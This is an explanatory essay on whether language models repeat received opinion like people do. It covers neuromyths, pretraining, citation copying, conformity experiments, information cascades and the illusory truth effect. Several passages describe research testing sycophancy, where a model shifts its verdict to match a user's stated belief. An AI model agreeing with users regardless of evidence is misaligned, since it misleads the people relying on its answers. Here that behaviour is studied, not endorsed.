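# Do language models mirror human credulity? How people and machines repeat received opinion

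## What is being compared when people and language models repeat received opinion?

A received opinion is a claim that people accept and repeat because others do, not because they have checked it. Large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, learn to write by predicting text that people wrote, which contains many received opinions, some of them false. Psychologists and computer scientists have therefore begun asking these programs the questions they ask people, to find out whether the programs repeat the same errors and whether they do so for comparable reasons.

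Suppose a dinner guest repeats the notion that people use only ten per cent of their brains, somebody remarks on how much potential that leaves, and the talk moves on. The same evening, a teacher asks a chat assistant which exercises would help her pupils to "unlock the other 90 %", a phrase from a test question in *Large language models outperform humans in identifying neuromyths* (Richter, Spitzer and colleagues, 2025). Suppose the assistant lists five exercises without commenting on the figure. Both the guest and the assistant passed the claim along, although the guest stated it and the assistant only built on it.

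The claim that we use only ten per cent of our brains is false. Beyerstein, then at Simon Fraser University, gave the main reasons in *Do we really use only 10 percent of our brains?* Brain tissue takes a lot of energy to grow and run, losing far less than nine-tenths of it is catastrophic, and neither electrical stimulation during surgery nor brain imaging has found idle regions. He also tried to find out where the figure came from. The American psychologist William James liked to tell general audiences that the average person achieves only a small part of their potential. *Do we only use 10 percent of our brain?* (2024), from the McGovern Institute, a brain research centre at MIT, cites a 1907 passage in which James wrote of "only a small part of our possible mental and physical resources". As far as Beyerstein could discover, James never gave a percentage or tied the remark to an amount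 of brain matter. Later self-help writers turned ten per cent of capacity into ten per cent of the brain, and in 1936 the journalist Lowell Thomas credited the claim to James in his preface to Dale Carnegie's *How to Win Friends and Influence People*. Others credited Albert Einstein, but staff at the Einstein archives searched on Beyerstein's behalf and found no such remark.

Many people still believe the claim. Macdonald, Germine and colleagues (2017) surveyed American volunteers online in 2014 and 2015 for *Dispelling the Myth*. In their sample, 36 per cent of the general public marked the claim true, as did 33 per cent of educators and 14 per cent of people who had taken many university courses on the brain.

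### Repeating, believing, checking and vouching

Received opinion can be true. Most people who believe that the Earth circles the Sun have never made an observation that would settle the matter, but they are right to believe it because generations of astronomers had every opportunity to find an error. Credulity is a readiness to accept a claim on weaker grounds than it needs. For example, a friend's word is enough to accept a claim about when dinner starts, but not one about how the cerebral cortex works. Because credulity depends on both the claim and the grounds for it, a single answer cannot establish it. An investigator has to vary the grounds and see whether acceptance varies with them.

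Truth-bias is related to credulity but easier to measure. *Reasoning Isn't Enough*, an evaluation of language models as judges of truth, defines it as the likelihood of judging a statement true regardless of whether it is true. A strong truth-bias is consistent with credulity but does not prove it, since a judge who sees mostly true statements makes few mistakes by leaning toward "true".

Repeating a claim also differs from believing it, checking it and vouching for it. Repeating a claim means restating it or building on it, as the teacher's question did. Beyerstein repeats the ten-per-cent sentence in order to refute it. Believing a claim means being disposed to rely on it, for instance by paying for a course that promises to wake up the idle nine-tenths. Checking a claim means looking for evidence that could count against it, as Beyerstein did on a small scale when he enquired at the Einstein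 archives. Vouching for a claim means telling listeners they can rely on it and accepting some blame if it proves wrong. A guest who says "I read somewhere that" repeats a claim without quite vouching for it. Thomas vouched for the claim in print and used James's name to support it.

People can repeat an opinion without believing it, as a bored guest may do. With a language model, an investigator observes only the repetition and has to argue that a belief lies behind it. Koopman and Zuccon (2025), in *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths*, put 50 popular myths to several models and counted each answer of "True" as a belief. Surveys of people use much the same rule, but a researcher who doubts a person's answer can also look at what the person does later. A model that answers a single question and stops provides no later behavior to check, so its score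 measures only its answers. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, recommends keeping words such as "belief" and "intention" for carefully specified functional roles, arguing that present models have no unified beliefs of the human kind.

Vouching raises a different difficulty, because an unqualified, well-phrased assertion reads as though somebody stands behind it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which Lin discusses, the airline's chatbot had misinformed a customer. The tribunal held the airline liable and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot could be separately responsible, so if anyone vouched for the answer, it was the airline.

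### How a language model produces text

Given a stretch of text, a language model computes a probability for each token (a short word or a chunk of a longer one) that might come next. *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models* (Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with GPT-3, an older OpenAI model. After the words "John took his hat and", GPT-3 gave "left" a probability of 31 per cent, "went" 19, "coat" 13 and "put" 12. Software then picks either the most probable token or a random one weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the text and feeds the longer text back in. Repeating this many times produces a paragraph. Earlier text strongly affects what comes next. When the same five words ended a story about a man who had felt out of sorts all day, GPT-3's continuation had John take his groceries home and go straight to bed.

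The probabilities come from training. In the first stage, pretraining, developers run the model over a very large corpus of text and adjust its weights, the numbers inside the network that determine its output. GPT-3's corpus was roughly 500 billion words, which Griffin and colleagues equate to ten millennia of fast speech. The standard objective is to minimise cross-entropy, the average penalty over the whole corpus. The penalty at each position in the text is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that the writer actually used. If the writer continued John's sentence with "left", the penalty on GPT-3's figures is −ln 0.31, or about 1.17; if the writer chose "put", it is −ln 0.12, or about 2.12. The formula measures how well the model predicts the text, so it reflects truth only to the extent that the text is true.

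A base model is a model that has had only pretraining. It continues the text it is given, so it may follow a question with three more, as a page of exam questions would, instead of answering it. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training, which is further training on example answers, on ratings from people or other programs, and on tasks whose results they can check. Lin stresses that post-training alters the same weights as pretraining, so developers cannot simply remove it to recover a neutral model. What a current assistant does with the ten-per-cent claim therefore depends on what its developers rewarded as well as on what its corpus contained.

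A language model's weights stay fixed during ordinary use, so any information specific to a conversation has to reach the model through its context window, the text it processes when it answers. This text includes the developer's standing instructions and the conversation so far. In search-assisted answering, software sends a query to a search engine or document store and adds the passages it gets back to the context window before the model answers. Koopman and Zuccon built a small version of this. For each myth, their software fetched one passage from a general collection of web text and added it to the question. A fetched passage may refute the myth or repeat it.

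Some products also store notes about a user outside the model and insert them into later conversations, so the assistant seems to remember the person even though its weights have not changed. The same wrong answer about the brain, word for word, can therefore come from the training corpus, a passage the software just retrieved, a stored note, or the question itself.

### Three claims and what would test them

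The question whether models mirror human credulity runs together three claims, any of which could be true without the others.

One claim is that models repeat the falsehoods that people repeat. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tests this with 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a misconception, in 38 categories including health, law, finance and politics. An imitative falsehood is a false answer that a model gives because such answers are likely in human text. The claim would be supported if models gave the same wrong answers as people to the same questions, and erred more often on them than on equally hard questions that no popular misconception surrounds. It fails if models mostly answer such questions correctly, or if their errors cluster where people make few, as with invented references to court cases.

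The correct answer to every item on Koopman and Zuccon's list is "False", so a program that always answered "False" would get a perfect score. Macdonald and colleagues mixed true and false statements about the brain, as did Richter and colleagues. Richter and colleagues also presented each misconception both as a bare statement and within a practical question based on it, like the teacher's. A model could reject the statement and still supply the exercises. Whether that model "repeats the falsehood" depends on which form the investigator counts, and the practical question is probably closer to what teachers type.

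Another claim is that repetition sways models as it sways people. Psychologists call the human tendency the illusory truth effect: people judge a statement to be truer when they have met it before. For a model, a sentence may be repeated thousands of times in the training corpus and so affect the weights, or it may be repeated several times within one context window. Griffin and colleagues had to address this difference when they designed an experiment that both people and GPT-3 could take. They ruled out presenting a statement in one prompt and asking for a rating in another, because GPT-3 retained nothing between prompts. They also decided against training the model further on the statements, which they thought was more like learning facts at school than hearing a remark twice.

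As a safeguard, their participants rate statements such as "The Slateford Aqueduct has 100 arches" on six-point scales for truth, interest, importance and sentiment (how sad or cheerful the statement is). If participants who have already rated how interesting a statement is later give it a higher truth rating than participants who see it for the first time, that would support the claim, provided that ratings of importance or cheerfulness do not rise in the same way. If every rating rises, repetition is changing how participants use the scale, not their judgement of truth. If no rating rises, the claim fails for repetition within the context window, and the question about the corpus stays open. The repeats must also carry no new evidence, because a listener has good reason to be more confident when ten people have each looked into a matter and agree about it.

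The remaining claim is that a model adopts the beliefs of the person it is answering, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. Koopman and Zuccon tested this by giving the models each myth on its own, then after the words "I'm very sceptical of", and then after "I truly believe". The added words reveal what the person believes but give no information about psychology. The claim gains support if the model's verdict shifts to match the stated belief, and loses some if the verdict stays the same in all three versions. Responding more gently to a believer while giving the same verdict would not count as a change of belief.

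A model is sometimes right to change its answer, however, because a user may offer good evidence and normally knows his or her own circumstances best. *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026), a paper on how models respond to pressure from users, includes an instruction for the model to re-check its answer, but not change it just because a user insists, repeats a claim, claims expertise, appeals to emotion or reports that others agree. The model is to accept facts about the user's own situation that only the user could know. A fair test of sycophancy needs to make the same distinction, or it will penalise a model for accepting a legitimate correction.

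The comparison also needs to separate the user's influence from that of the documents. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) distinguishes failing to judge the credibility of sources from sycophancy, which is following the user's preferences. Koopman and Zuccon's experiment can separate the two. In one condition, they had a model write a short passage defending each myth, then supplied that passage as if a search had found it. If the answer to a neutrally worded question then changes, the change is due to the document rather than the user.

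### Two meanings of "mirror"

People who call language models mirrors can mean different things. In *From tools to thieves* (2025), a study of the metaphors the public uses for AI, one respondent described a mirror "able to reflect the content of humanity" that it had been exposed to. The neuroscientist Sejnowski (2022) discussed three interviews with language models that led to wildly different conclusions about whether the models were intelligent. He suggested that the models' apparent intelligence might be a reflection of the interviewer's. He told the Salk Institute (2023) that when he talked to ChatGPT, it seemed as though another neuroscientist was talking back.

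The first kind of mirror would repeat received opinion as it appeared in the training text, which is not quite the same as public opinion. Someone who repeats the ten-per-cent figure at dinner adds nothing to that text, but a psychologist who refutes it writes an article. Koopman and Zuccon expect that the training data included both the myths and their refutations. A model could therefore reproduce the balance of its corpus faithfully and still differ from survey respondents. Post-training adds the preferences of developers and raters, who are neither the public nor the reader.

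The second kind would return the opinion of whoever is typing, and it can use more than the question to do so. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) reports that Google's Gemini can draw on a user's whole web search history, and that the Meta AI app tailors its responses with data from Facebook and Instagram. It also reviews work on models that imitate a user's writing style to send email for them. Imitating a user's style is weaker than agreeing with them, because an assistant could adopt their vocabulary and still contradict them on every point of fact.

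The claim about shared falsehoods concerns whether models reflect the public, as recorded in the corpus, and the claim about sycophancy concerns whether they reflect the individual user. Repetition can fall under either claim, depending on whether it occurred in the corpus or in the conversation. When a user who believes the ten-per-cent figure asks about it and the model agrees, the answer doesn't show which of the two the model is reflecting. A user who doubts a popular claim provides a more informative test, because a model that followed the public would assert the claim, while one that followed the user would deny it. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026) includes a test prompt in which the user explicitly tells the model to choose between trusting "the anonymous texts that trained you" and trusting the user.

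## Do people pass on claims without checking them?

People don't reliably report whether they check a claim before repeating it, because few like to admit that they don't. In *Read before you cite!*, Simkin and Roychowdhury compare the question "Do you read all of the papers that you cite?" to those psychologists include in questionnaires to catch dishonest respondents. Researchers have therefore looked for traces of unchecked repetition, such as a link that a user forwarded without clicking on it, or a misprint that appears in dozens of reference lists. These traces are better evidence of what people did than of what they believed.

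### Links that people share without opening

*Sharing without clicking on news in social media* (Sundar and colleagues, 2024) analysed more than 35 million public Facebook posts from 2017 to 2020 that contained links. About 75 per cent of the forwarded links were "shares without clicks", passed on by users who had not opened them first. Users did this more often with politically extreme content and with content that matched their own politics, and partisans did it more than neutral users. Sundar told Penn State, his university, that the figure surprised him because he had assumed that people who share something have read it and thought about it.

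The researchers also looked at 2,969 links to false stories. Conservatives did about 77 per cent of the sharing and liberals about 14 per cent. However, 76 to 82 per cent of these links came from conservative news sites, so the gap probably has more to do with which false stories were circulating than with how careful each group was.

Someone who shares an article without clicking the link may still have read it, perhaps on the newspaper's own site before forwarding a friend's post about it. They may also not believe it, since people sometimes share things to mock them. Even a click is poor evidence of checking, because a person can read an article to the end and do nothing to find out whether it is true. The 75 per cent may therefore overstate how many people shared something they had not read, and understate how many shared something they had not checked.

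For *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media*, Pennycook and colleagues showed Americans 30 true and false headlines about COVID-19, laid out as Facebook posts. The review *Determinants of individuals' belief in fake news* gives the sample as 2,000. In the first of two studies, the researchers randomly assigned participants either to judge whether each headline was accurate or to say whether they would share it. Those who judged accuracy distinguished true headlines from false ones far better than those who decided what to share. Many participants were apparently willing to share headlines that they would have recognised as false if asked to judge their accuracy.

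*Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy* considers two explanations for why people share false claims. They may forget to think about accuracy, or they may know the claims are false and share them anyway, for instance to provoke others. A reminder about accuracy should help in the first case and make little difference in the second. In their second study, Pennycook and colleagues asked some participants to rate the accuracy of a single headline unrelated to COVID-19 before choosing what to share. This nearly tripled the gap between their willingness to share true headlines and false ones, which supports the first explanation. Participants might instead have guessed what the researchers hoped to see, although some experiments of this kind make that less likely by presenting the accuracy question as a pretest for a different study. The participants were also only stating intentions, and the gap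 could still be small after nearly tripling.

Carelessly sharing a false claim can affect other people even if the sharer doesn't believe it. *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach for reducing the spread* points out that merely seeing a false claim can increase later belief in it.

### References that scholars copy

Scholars are supposed to read what they cite, and their reference lists can be used to test whether they do. Simkin and Roychowdhury examined citations of a 1973 physics paper by Kosterlitz and Thouless. Of 4,300 citations, 196 contained a misprint, but there were only 45 different misprints, and one wrong page number appeared 78 times. They estimated the chance of two people independently making the same mistake in a four-digit page number at one in 10,000. That estimate is too low, because changing one digit of a four-digit number can give only 36 results.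 Even so, 78 identical errors are unlikely to be a coincidence, and most of these citers must have copied the reference from somebody else's list.

Let *T* be the total number of misprints and *D* the number of distinct ones. At least *T* − *D* = 151 citers repeated an existing misprint. If the other 45 all consulted the original, the share of citers who did so, *R*, is roughly *D*/*T* = 45/196, or 0.23. But people who copy a reference can also introduce a new error, so some of the 45 may not have consulted the original either. Simkin and Roychowdhury therefore built a small model. Each new citer finds the reference in an earlier paper, then consults the original with probability *R* or copies the reference, misprints included, with probability 1 − *R*. Either way, the citer adds a new misprint with probability *M*. After *N* citations the model predicts *D* = *NM* distinct misprints and,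 once the proportions have settled down, *T* = *NM*/(*R* + *M* − *MR*) in total. Solving for *R* gives

*R* = (*D*/*T*) × (*N* − *T*)/(*N* − *D*) ≈ 0.22.

The estimate falls to 0.17 after allowing for the likelihood that the first citation was correct and misprints needed time to build up. This is the basis for the paper's conclusion that only about 20 per cent of citers read the original.

Simkin and Roychowdhury count as a reader anyone who consulted the original or another trusted source, such as a well-used database, when compiling the reference. A physicist who studied the paper closely as a student and later copied the reference from a colleague would therefore count as a non-reader. They reply to this objection that before the internet, copying a reference saved almost no effort over typing it from the original, and that someone who used a faulty reference to find the paper would probably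 have noticed the fault. Both replies are reasonable, but neither rules out such a case. They also acknowledge in *An introduction to the theory of citing* that citations with misprints are not a representative sample, because readers produce a smaller share of them than of citations in general.

An earlier count by Broadus found less copying. *Theory of citing* (2011) describes how he examined 148 papers that cited both a renowned book and an article whose title the book had misquoted. *Stochastic modeling of citation slips* reports that 34 of them, or 23 per cent, repeated the book's mistake. That is a minimum, since an author could have copied the correct title from a third source. Copying is evidently common, but these counts do not establish a rate for scholarship as a whole.

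In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, Greenberg (2009) asked whether citing can distort the evidence for a claim as well as introduce errors such as wrong page numbers. Greenberg, a neurologist, studied a belief about the muscle disease inclusion body myositis. Many specialists held that patients' muscle fibres produce β amyloid, a protein known for its role in Alzheimer's disease, and are injured by it. He collected all 242 English-language PubMed papers that addressed this belief and the 675 citations they used to support their statements about it.

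Ten of the papers contained the most important experimental data. Four, all from the same laboratory, supported the belief, and six weakened or refuted it. Three of the six came from independent laboratories and covered 35 patients, of whom 28 had no affected muscle fibres and seven had five or fewer. A typical biopsy section contains thousands of fibres. Yet the four supportive papers received 94 per cent of the 214 citations to the ten papers' data. Later authors left out the critical results, although nobody had published a rebuttal of them.

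Review articles did much to spread the belief. Greenberg traced every chain of citations that supported it and found that 63 per cent ran through one review, which reported no data of its own. The claims also became more certain as they were repeated. One paper suggested that certain deposits "may represent early changes" in the disease, and a later paper cited it when stating as fact that the deposits come first. Nine of the 37 citations given for this point about timing were to papers that contained nothing about timing.

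Some of this neglect was deliberate. Two of the six neglected papers came from the same laboratory as the four supportive ones. Its researchers cited other papers with data on β amyloid 104 times but never cited one of these two, and they almost certainly knew their own results. Greenberg's network therefore includes both authors who didn't check the evidence and authors who knew it and cited selectively, and a citation count cannot distinguish them. The network also covers a single belief, which he selected because it mattered for patients, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens in medicine.

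There are similar cases in other fields. In *Scientific telephone*, Drotos, Larson and McMullin (2024) traced a widely quoted estimate of how much of the planet lichens cover to a 1987 publication that was not peer-reviewed and gave no evidence for the number. They found the estimate in 76 academic articles, which other authors had cited 4,125 times, and in some places the number had changed. *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* maps the citations behind figures on food and water much as Greenberg did, and the larger of its two networks contains 2,926 documents.

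Corrections can spread unchecked too. *Academic urban legends* (Rekdal, 2014) investigates the story that spinach owes its reputation for iron to a misplaced decimal point. In an extract published by the Norwegian National Research Ethics Committees, Rekdal says he found the story in a 1995 medical article by Larsson, who cited a 1981 article by Hamblin. Rekdal followed the references back, as the criminologist Mike Sutton had done before him. According to The Scholarly Kitchen (2014), a blog about academic publishing, they found no 1930s study correcting an earlier measurement, and no decimal error to correct. The names of the German scientists who had supposedly found the mistake varied between versions of the story. Popeye's creator, whom people often blame for the iron story, had recommended spinach for its vitamin A.

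Spinach is not an especially good source of iron, so people who repeated the decimal-point story reached a true conclusion from an unsupported history. *The wrong old narrative* later reported a real decimal error about the iron in dried peas and beans, in a 1939 article in *Science*. The researcher Arnold Bender may have misremembered that error as being about spinach.

Perhaps the clearest sign that authors cite work they have not read comes from *Affirmative citation bias in scientific myth debunking* (Letrud and Hernes, 2019). Letrud and Hernes examined 613 articles that cited one of three publications exposing a scientific myth. Of these, 468 (76 per cent) affirmed the myth, 105 were neutral and only 40 rejected it. An author who copies a reference from another list may still know the paper well, but one who affirms a myth while citing its refutation probably has not read the refutation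 carefully.

### Agreement in public and in private

People sometimes repeat a claim even when they can see good evidence against it. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked participants to say which of three lines matched a reference line in length. Each participant first heard several other people, secretly working for Asch, give the same wrong answer. The 123 participants answered wrongly in 36.8 per cent of these trials (Franzen and Mader, 2023, *The power of social influence*). A later analysis of 44 close replications found an average error rate of 25 per cent.

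Franzen and Mader repeated the experiment with students in Bern, of whom 202 gave usable results. Each participant sat among five confederates, who gave the wrong answer in six of ten rounds. Participants who were not paid for accuracy answered wrongly in 33 per cent of those rounds, and the rate ranged from 10 to 47 per cent between rounds. Participants who earned one Swiss franc for each correct answer had an error rate of 25 per cent. Almost nobody answered wrongly when the confederates answered correctly, so the errors were not simply due to poor eyesight or difficult lines.

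These are percentages of answers, so they can mislead readers about how many people conform. In a replication in Bosnia and Herzegovina, the error rate was 35 per cent, but 59 per cent of participants went along with the group at least once, according to *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity*.

Franzen and Mader then asked the same students five political questions, again after the confederates had answered. When the confederates favoured giving trade unions more power, 72 per cent of participants did too, compared with 29 per cent when the confederates opposed it. Across the five questions, the average difference was 38 percentage points. The questions were moderate and general, and some students may not have thought much about them, so people might conform less on issues where they have stronger convictions.

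None of this shows what the participants believed. A student may see which line matches but say the wrong number to avoid standing out, which psychologists call compliance. Another may accept the group's answer because five people seem more likely to be right than one. Researchers usually separate the two by having some participants answer aloud and others in private. *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity* accepts this logic but criticises how researchers have applied it, because the two conditions use different people and answering privately while everyone else speaks aloud is itself an odd situation.

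In Bern, the one-franc reward lowered the error rate by eight percentage points. This suggests that some of the conforming students knew the right answer, although the money may also have made them look more carefully. The cause of the remaining errors is unclear.

Paying people to be accurate sometimes makes them conform more. Franzen and Mader describe an experiment by Baron and colleagues with 90 participants, in which paying for accuracy cut conformity by about half on an easy eyewitness task but increased it on a hard one. In another experiment, 391 people answered trivia questions online while they could see the most popular answer, and paying them made them choose that answer more often. We would expect this if people partly use others as a source of information, since someone who is paid for a correct answer but doesn't know it has good reason to go with the majority.

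### How sensible copying can mislead a crowd

Following the majority works less well when its members are also following the majority. In an information cascade, people copy earlier choices one after another, so their own choices add no new evidence. The economist Abhijit Banerjee and, separately, Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch published models of this process in 1992.

Suppose people decide one after another whether to accept or reject a claim that is initially as likely to be true as false. Each person has one private piece of evidence, such as the result of a quick search, that points to the right answer with probability 2/3. They can see the earlier decisions but not the evidence behind them. Anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced overall follows their own piece.

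The first person has only her own evidence and follows it. The second person also follows his own evidence, even when it conflicts with her decision, because he then has one piece of evidence on each side. The first two decisions therefore show what both people found. Both are right with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, both are wrong with probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, and they disagree with probability 4/9. When they disagree, their evidence cancels out, and the third and fourth people are in the same position as the first two.

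Now suppose the first two people both accept the claim. A third person whose own evidence is against it has two pieces of evidence for it and one against, so he accepts it too. He would have accepted it whatever he found, so his decision gives the fourth person no information. She and everyone after her are in the same position he was, so copying begins as soon as one option leads by two.

A disagreement only restarts the process, so the chance that the cascade settles on the wrong answer depends on the two kinds of agreement:

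(1/9) / (1/9 + 4/9) = 1/5.

A person deciding alone is wrong with probability 1/3, so joining the cascade improves his chances. Copying is also the best choice for the third person, even when his own evidence contradicts the first two decisions. Each piece of evidence doubles the odds in favour of the answer it supports. The first two decisions make the odds four to one, and his contrary evidence reduces them to two to one, which still favours copying. If he followed his own evidence instead, he would be right only one time in three.

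Copying makes the group more likely to be wrong. On average, only 3.6 people decide before the copying starts, and those who copy them add no new evidence. The thousandth person sees almost a thousand matching decisions, but the odds that those decisions are right are still only four to one. If the same thousand people had compared their private evidence and gone with the majority, the chance of a wrong answer would have been far below one in a billion.

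Cascades of this kind are also easy to break. If one person published contrary evidence, the public odds would fall to two to one, and the next person whose own search also went against the crowd would be undecided and would stop copying. Greenberg calls what happened in the β amyloid literature an information cascade, but the one he found was not so easily corrected. Contrary data had been in print for years, yet few authors cited them, so anyone who relied on the reviews was unlikely to come across them. The simple model explains why copying can be reasonable, but not why people would overlook published evidence.

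### Many reports from one source

The people in the model know how the others reached their decisions, and they give copied decisions no extra weight. *The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019) reports five experiments, each with 240 American participants, that tested whether real people do the same.

In the first, participants read invented news articles about whether Japan's economy would continue to improve. One group read four optimistic articles, each citing a different expert, and one pessimistic article. A second group read the same articles, but the four optimistic ones all cited the same expert. A third group read only one article on each side. Participants then rated their agreement with the optimistic view from 0 to 100. Compared with the third group, ratings were 15 points higher in the four-expert group and 13 points higher in the single-expert group. The two-point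 difference between those groups was not statistically significant. Most participants could identify which experts the articles had cited, so they had not overlooked the repetition.

A reader could reasonably assume that journalists vet their experts, so that four journalists choosing the same expert would be some evidence that the expert is right. The second experiment therefore replaced the articles with student essays that all gave the same six facts in favour of a Swedish tax proposal. The increases were 12 points with separate sources and 11 with a shared one. In a further experiment, participants first said whether they would find agreement between articles more believable with separate sources or a shared one. Half chose separate sources. Even their ratings for separate and shared sources did not differ significantly, although the gap was six points and the groups were small enough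 to miss a real difference of that size.

The final experiment had a different result. Participants read reports that students had seen a bear on a school campus. Four reports from separate witnesses raised confidence by 23 points, but four reports that all relied on one witness raised it by only 4 points. People can evidently discount repetition when it is obvious that only one person was in a position to know. This is less obvious with an economic forecast, since each person who repeats it might have weighed the arguments independently.

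Later research has found more discounting of repeated sources, at least under favourable conditions. Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues, in *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*, suspected that four articles were too few to reveal it. They showed participants invented social media posts about genetically modified crops, starting with one for and one against, then adding nine more in favour, three at a time. Some participants saw a new expert cited in every supporting post, while others saw the same expert cited each time. Confidence rose by similar amounts in both groups after the first three posts were added, then kept rising with new experts but levelled off with the same one. A second experiment, in which the added posts opposed the crops, found the same pattern. The analyses included 132 participants in the first experiment and 146 in the second.

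The first three added posts only repeated one expert's opinion, so they would not have raised the confidence of anyone who gave no weight to repetition. The participants did become more confident, so they seem to have counted the same evidence more than once before they stopped. Some may have taken frequent citation as a sign that the expert was especially credible, as people often did in earlier work that Connor Desai and colleagues review. They also describe an experiment by Alister and colleagues in which only 23 per cent of participants consistently gave more weight to independent sources.

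The levelling-off may also be easier to find in an experiment than in everyday life. Connor Desai and colleagues excluded participants who misremembered which experts they had seen, and every post named its expert and institution. Someone who hears the ten-per-cent claim about the brain from four people at a dinner rarely learns where any of them got it, so they cannot tell whether to count it once or four times.

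## Does hearing a claim again make people believe it more?

People tend to believe a sentence more after reading it twice on the same screen, even though the repetition gives them no new evidence. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino first reported this illusory truth effect in 1977, and psychologists have since repeated the experiment in many forms. Hearing the ten-per-cent claim from four people at dinner is different, because a guest could take their agreement as evidence.

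### The standard experiment

*The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* (Hassan and Barber, 2021) describes the original study. Participants read a list of plausible statements, some true ("Lithium is the lightest of all metals") and some false ("The capybara is the largest of the marsupials"), and rated how true each one was. In two later sessions they did the same with a mix of statements, half new and half repeated from earlier sessions. Ratings of the repeated statements rose from one session to the next, as much for false statements as for true ones.

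*A psychometrics of individual differences in the truth effect* (Zajdler and Schnuerch, 2026) describes the three-phase structure that later experiments share. In the exposure phase, participants read a series of statements and often perform a small task on each, such as rating how interesting it is. A delay of a few minutes to several weeks follows. In the judgement phase, participants rate the truth of a longer series, half of it repeated from the exposure phase and half new. The effect is the average rating of the repeated statements minus that of the new ones.

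Researchers usually pick obscure statements, such as "The gestation period of a giraffe is 425 days", so that participants have little knowledge to go on. They also vary which statements each participant sees first, so that every statement is repeated for some people and new for others. A difference in ratings therefore cannot be due to the repeated statements being more plausible. Since the experimenter chooses what to repeat without regard to truth, repetition is no evidence that a statement is true. A participant who gives a repeated statement a higher rating is accepting it on slightly too little evidence.

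### How large the effect is

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies from 1977 to 2025, with 366 effect sizes and 31,184 participants. It included only comparisons between new statements and statements that participants had encountered once before. After correction for publication bias, the average effect was *g* = 0.37 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44).

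The statistic *g* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the ratings spread. If ratings follow a bell curve, a *g* of 0.37 means that a randomly chosen participant's average rating for repeated statements is higher than another participant's average for new ones about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if repetition had no effect. In Hassan and Barber's experiments, participants' average ratings of new statements had a standard deviation of just under 0.7 on a six-point scale. With that spread, a *g* of 0.37 is a difference of about a quarter of a point.

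In *Introducing the Truth Effect Database (TED)*, Lesche and Stump (2026) analysed 808,231 individual answers from 59 studies whose data were available. On rating scales converted to run from 0 to 1, repetition added 0.08, or roughly 0.4 of a point on a six-point scale. Where participants could only answer "true" or "false", repetition multiplied the odds of "true" by 1.87. According to their model, an average participant would call an average new statement true 51 per cent of the time and a repeated one 66 per cent. These estimates may be somewhat high, because the database does not include all the research and the analysis did not correct for unpublished results.

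There is good reason to suspect that null results are missing. An earlier review that Ye and colleagues cite found that 96 per cent of studies of the effect reported statistically significant results. When Ye and colleagues plotted each effect against its precision, the imprecise studies mostly reported large, significant effects, and few equally imprecise studies found no effect. They corrected for this by modelling how the reported effect grows with the square of a study's standard error, then estimating the effect for a hypothetical study with a standard error of zero. This correction is less accurate when results vary as much as these do. Ye and colleagues also had to estimate missing standard deviations for 136 of the effects, but the average stayed between 0.35 and 0.44 when they tried other plausible values.

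Few of the researchers had preregistered their studies by filing an analysis plan before collecting data. Without such a plan, readers cannot tell whether the researchers tried several analyses and reported the one that worked. Mostly for this reason, Ye and colleagues rated only 43 of the 182 studies as having a low risk of bias. They did not preregister their own review either. The effects in the low-risk studies did not differ significantly from those in the rest. The effect is therefore very unlikely to be an artefact of selective publication, but its exact size is less certain than the narrow confidence interval suggests. Nearly all the articles came from Europe and North America.

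The effect of repetition varies widely between experiments. The variances that Ye and colleagues report imply that the underlying effects have a standard deviation of about 0.45, which is larger than the average effect. In Lesche and Stump's data, the effect varied most from person to person, less from experiment to experiment, and least from statement to statement.

It would be natural to conclude that some people are simply more credulous than others, but researchers have struggled to identify them. Some studies link the effect to traits such as a preference for deliberation, while others find no link. Zajdler and Schnuerch suspect that many of the experiments measured individuals too crudely to settle the matter. A score's reliability, meaning how well it would agree with the same person's score in a repeat of the experiment, is

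*ρ* = *γ*² / (*γ*² + 2/*L*),

where *L* is the number of repeated statements each person rates (with an equal number of new ones) and *γ* is the spread of true effects between people divided by the random variation in a single person's answers. Across the datasets they examined, the median *γ* was 0.41. With 20 statements of each kind, that gives a reliability of 0.63, which is too low to say with much confidence which individuals repetition sways most.

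### What happens at the first encounter

Much of the variation between experiments depends on what people do or learn when they first encounter a statement. The table gives Ye and colleagues' estimates for the main conditions. The estimates are not adjusted for one another, so a difference between two rows may partly reflect other differences between the experiments.

| Condition | *g* | 95% interval | Number of effects |
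|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary statements | 0.41 | 0.33 to 0.48 | 309 |
| News headlines | 0.17 | 0.01 to 0.34 | 43 |
| First exposure: reading or listening only | 0.47 | 0.34 to 0.60 | 73 |
| First exposure: unrelated task | 0.42 | 0.34 to 0.50 | 213 |
| First exposure: judging truth | 0.10 | −0.03 to 0.23 | 78 |
| No sign of whether the statement is true | 0.43 | 0.36 to 0.50 | 287 |
| Statement marked true | 0.70 | 0.51 to 0.88 | 33 |
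| Statement marked false | −0.18 | −0.33 to −0.03 | 40 |
| General warning at first exposure | 0.34 | 0.25 to 0.43 | 163 |
| No general warning at first exposure | 0.44 | 0.32 to 0.57 | 41 |

The effect of repetition on belief is less than half as large for headlines as for ordinary statements. Ye and colleagues suggest that researchers often chose headlines without checking that their truth was unclear, and that the look of a social media post may make readers wary. Applying the overall average to fake news therefore probably overstates the effect of a single exposure.

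Asking people to judge whether a claim is true when they first read it nearly removes the effect of repetition. Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues showed this in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust* (2025), using claims about products from invented brands. In their first experiment, 527 participants read the claims without judging them and later rated the repeated claims as truer than new ones. In the second, participants judged the truth of each claim as they first read it, and the difference disappeared.

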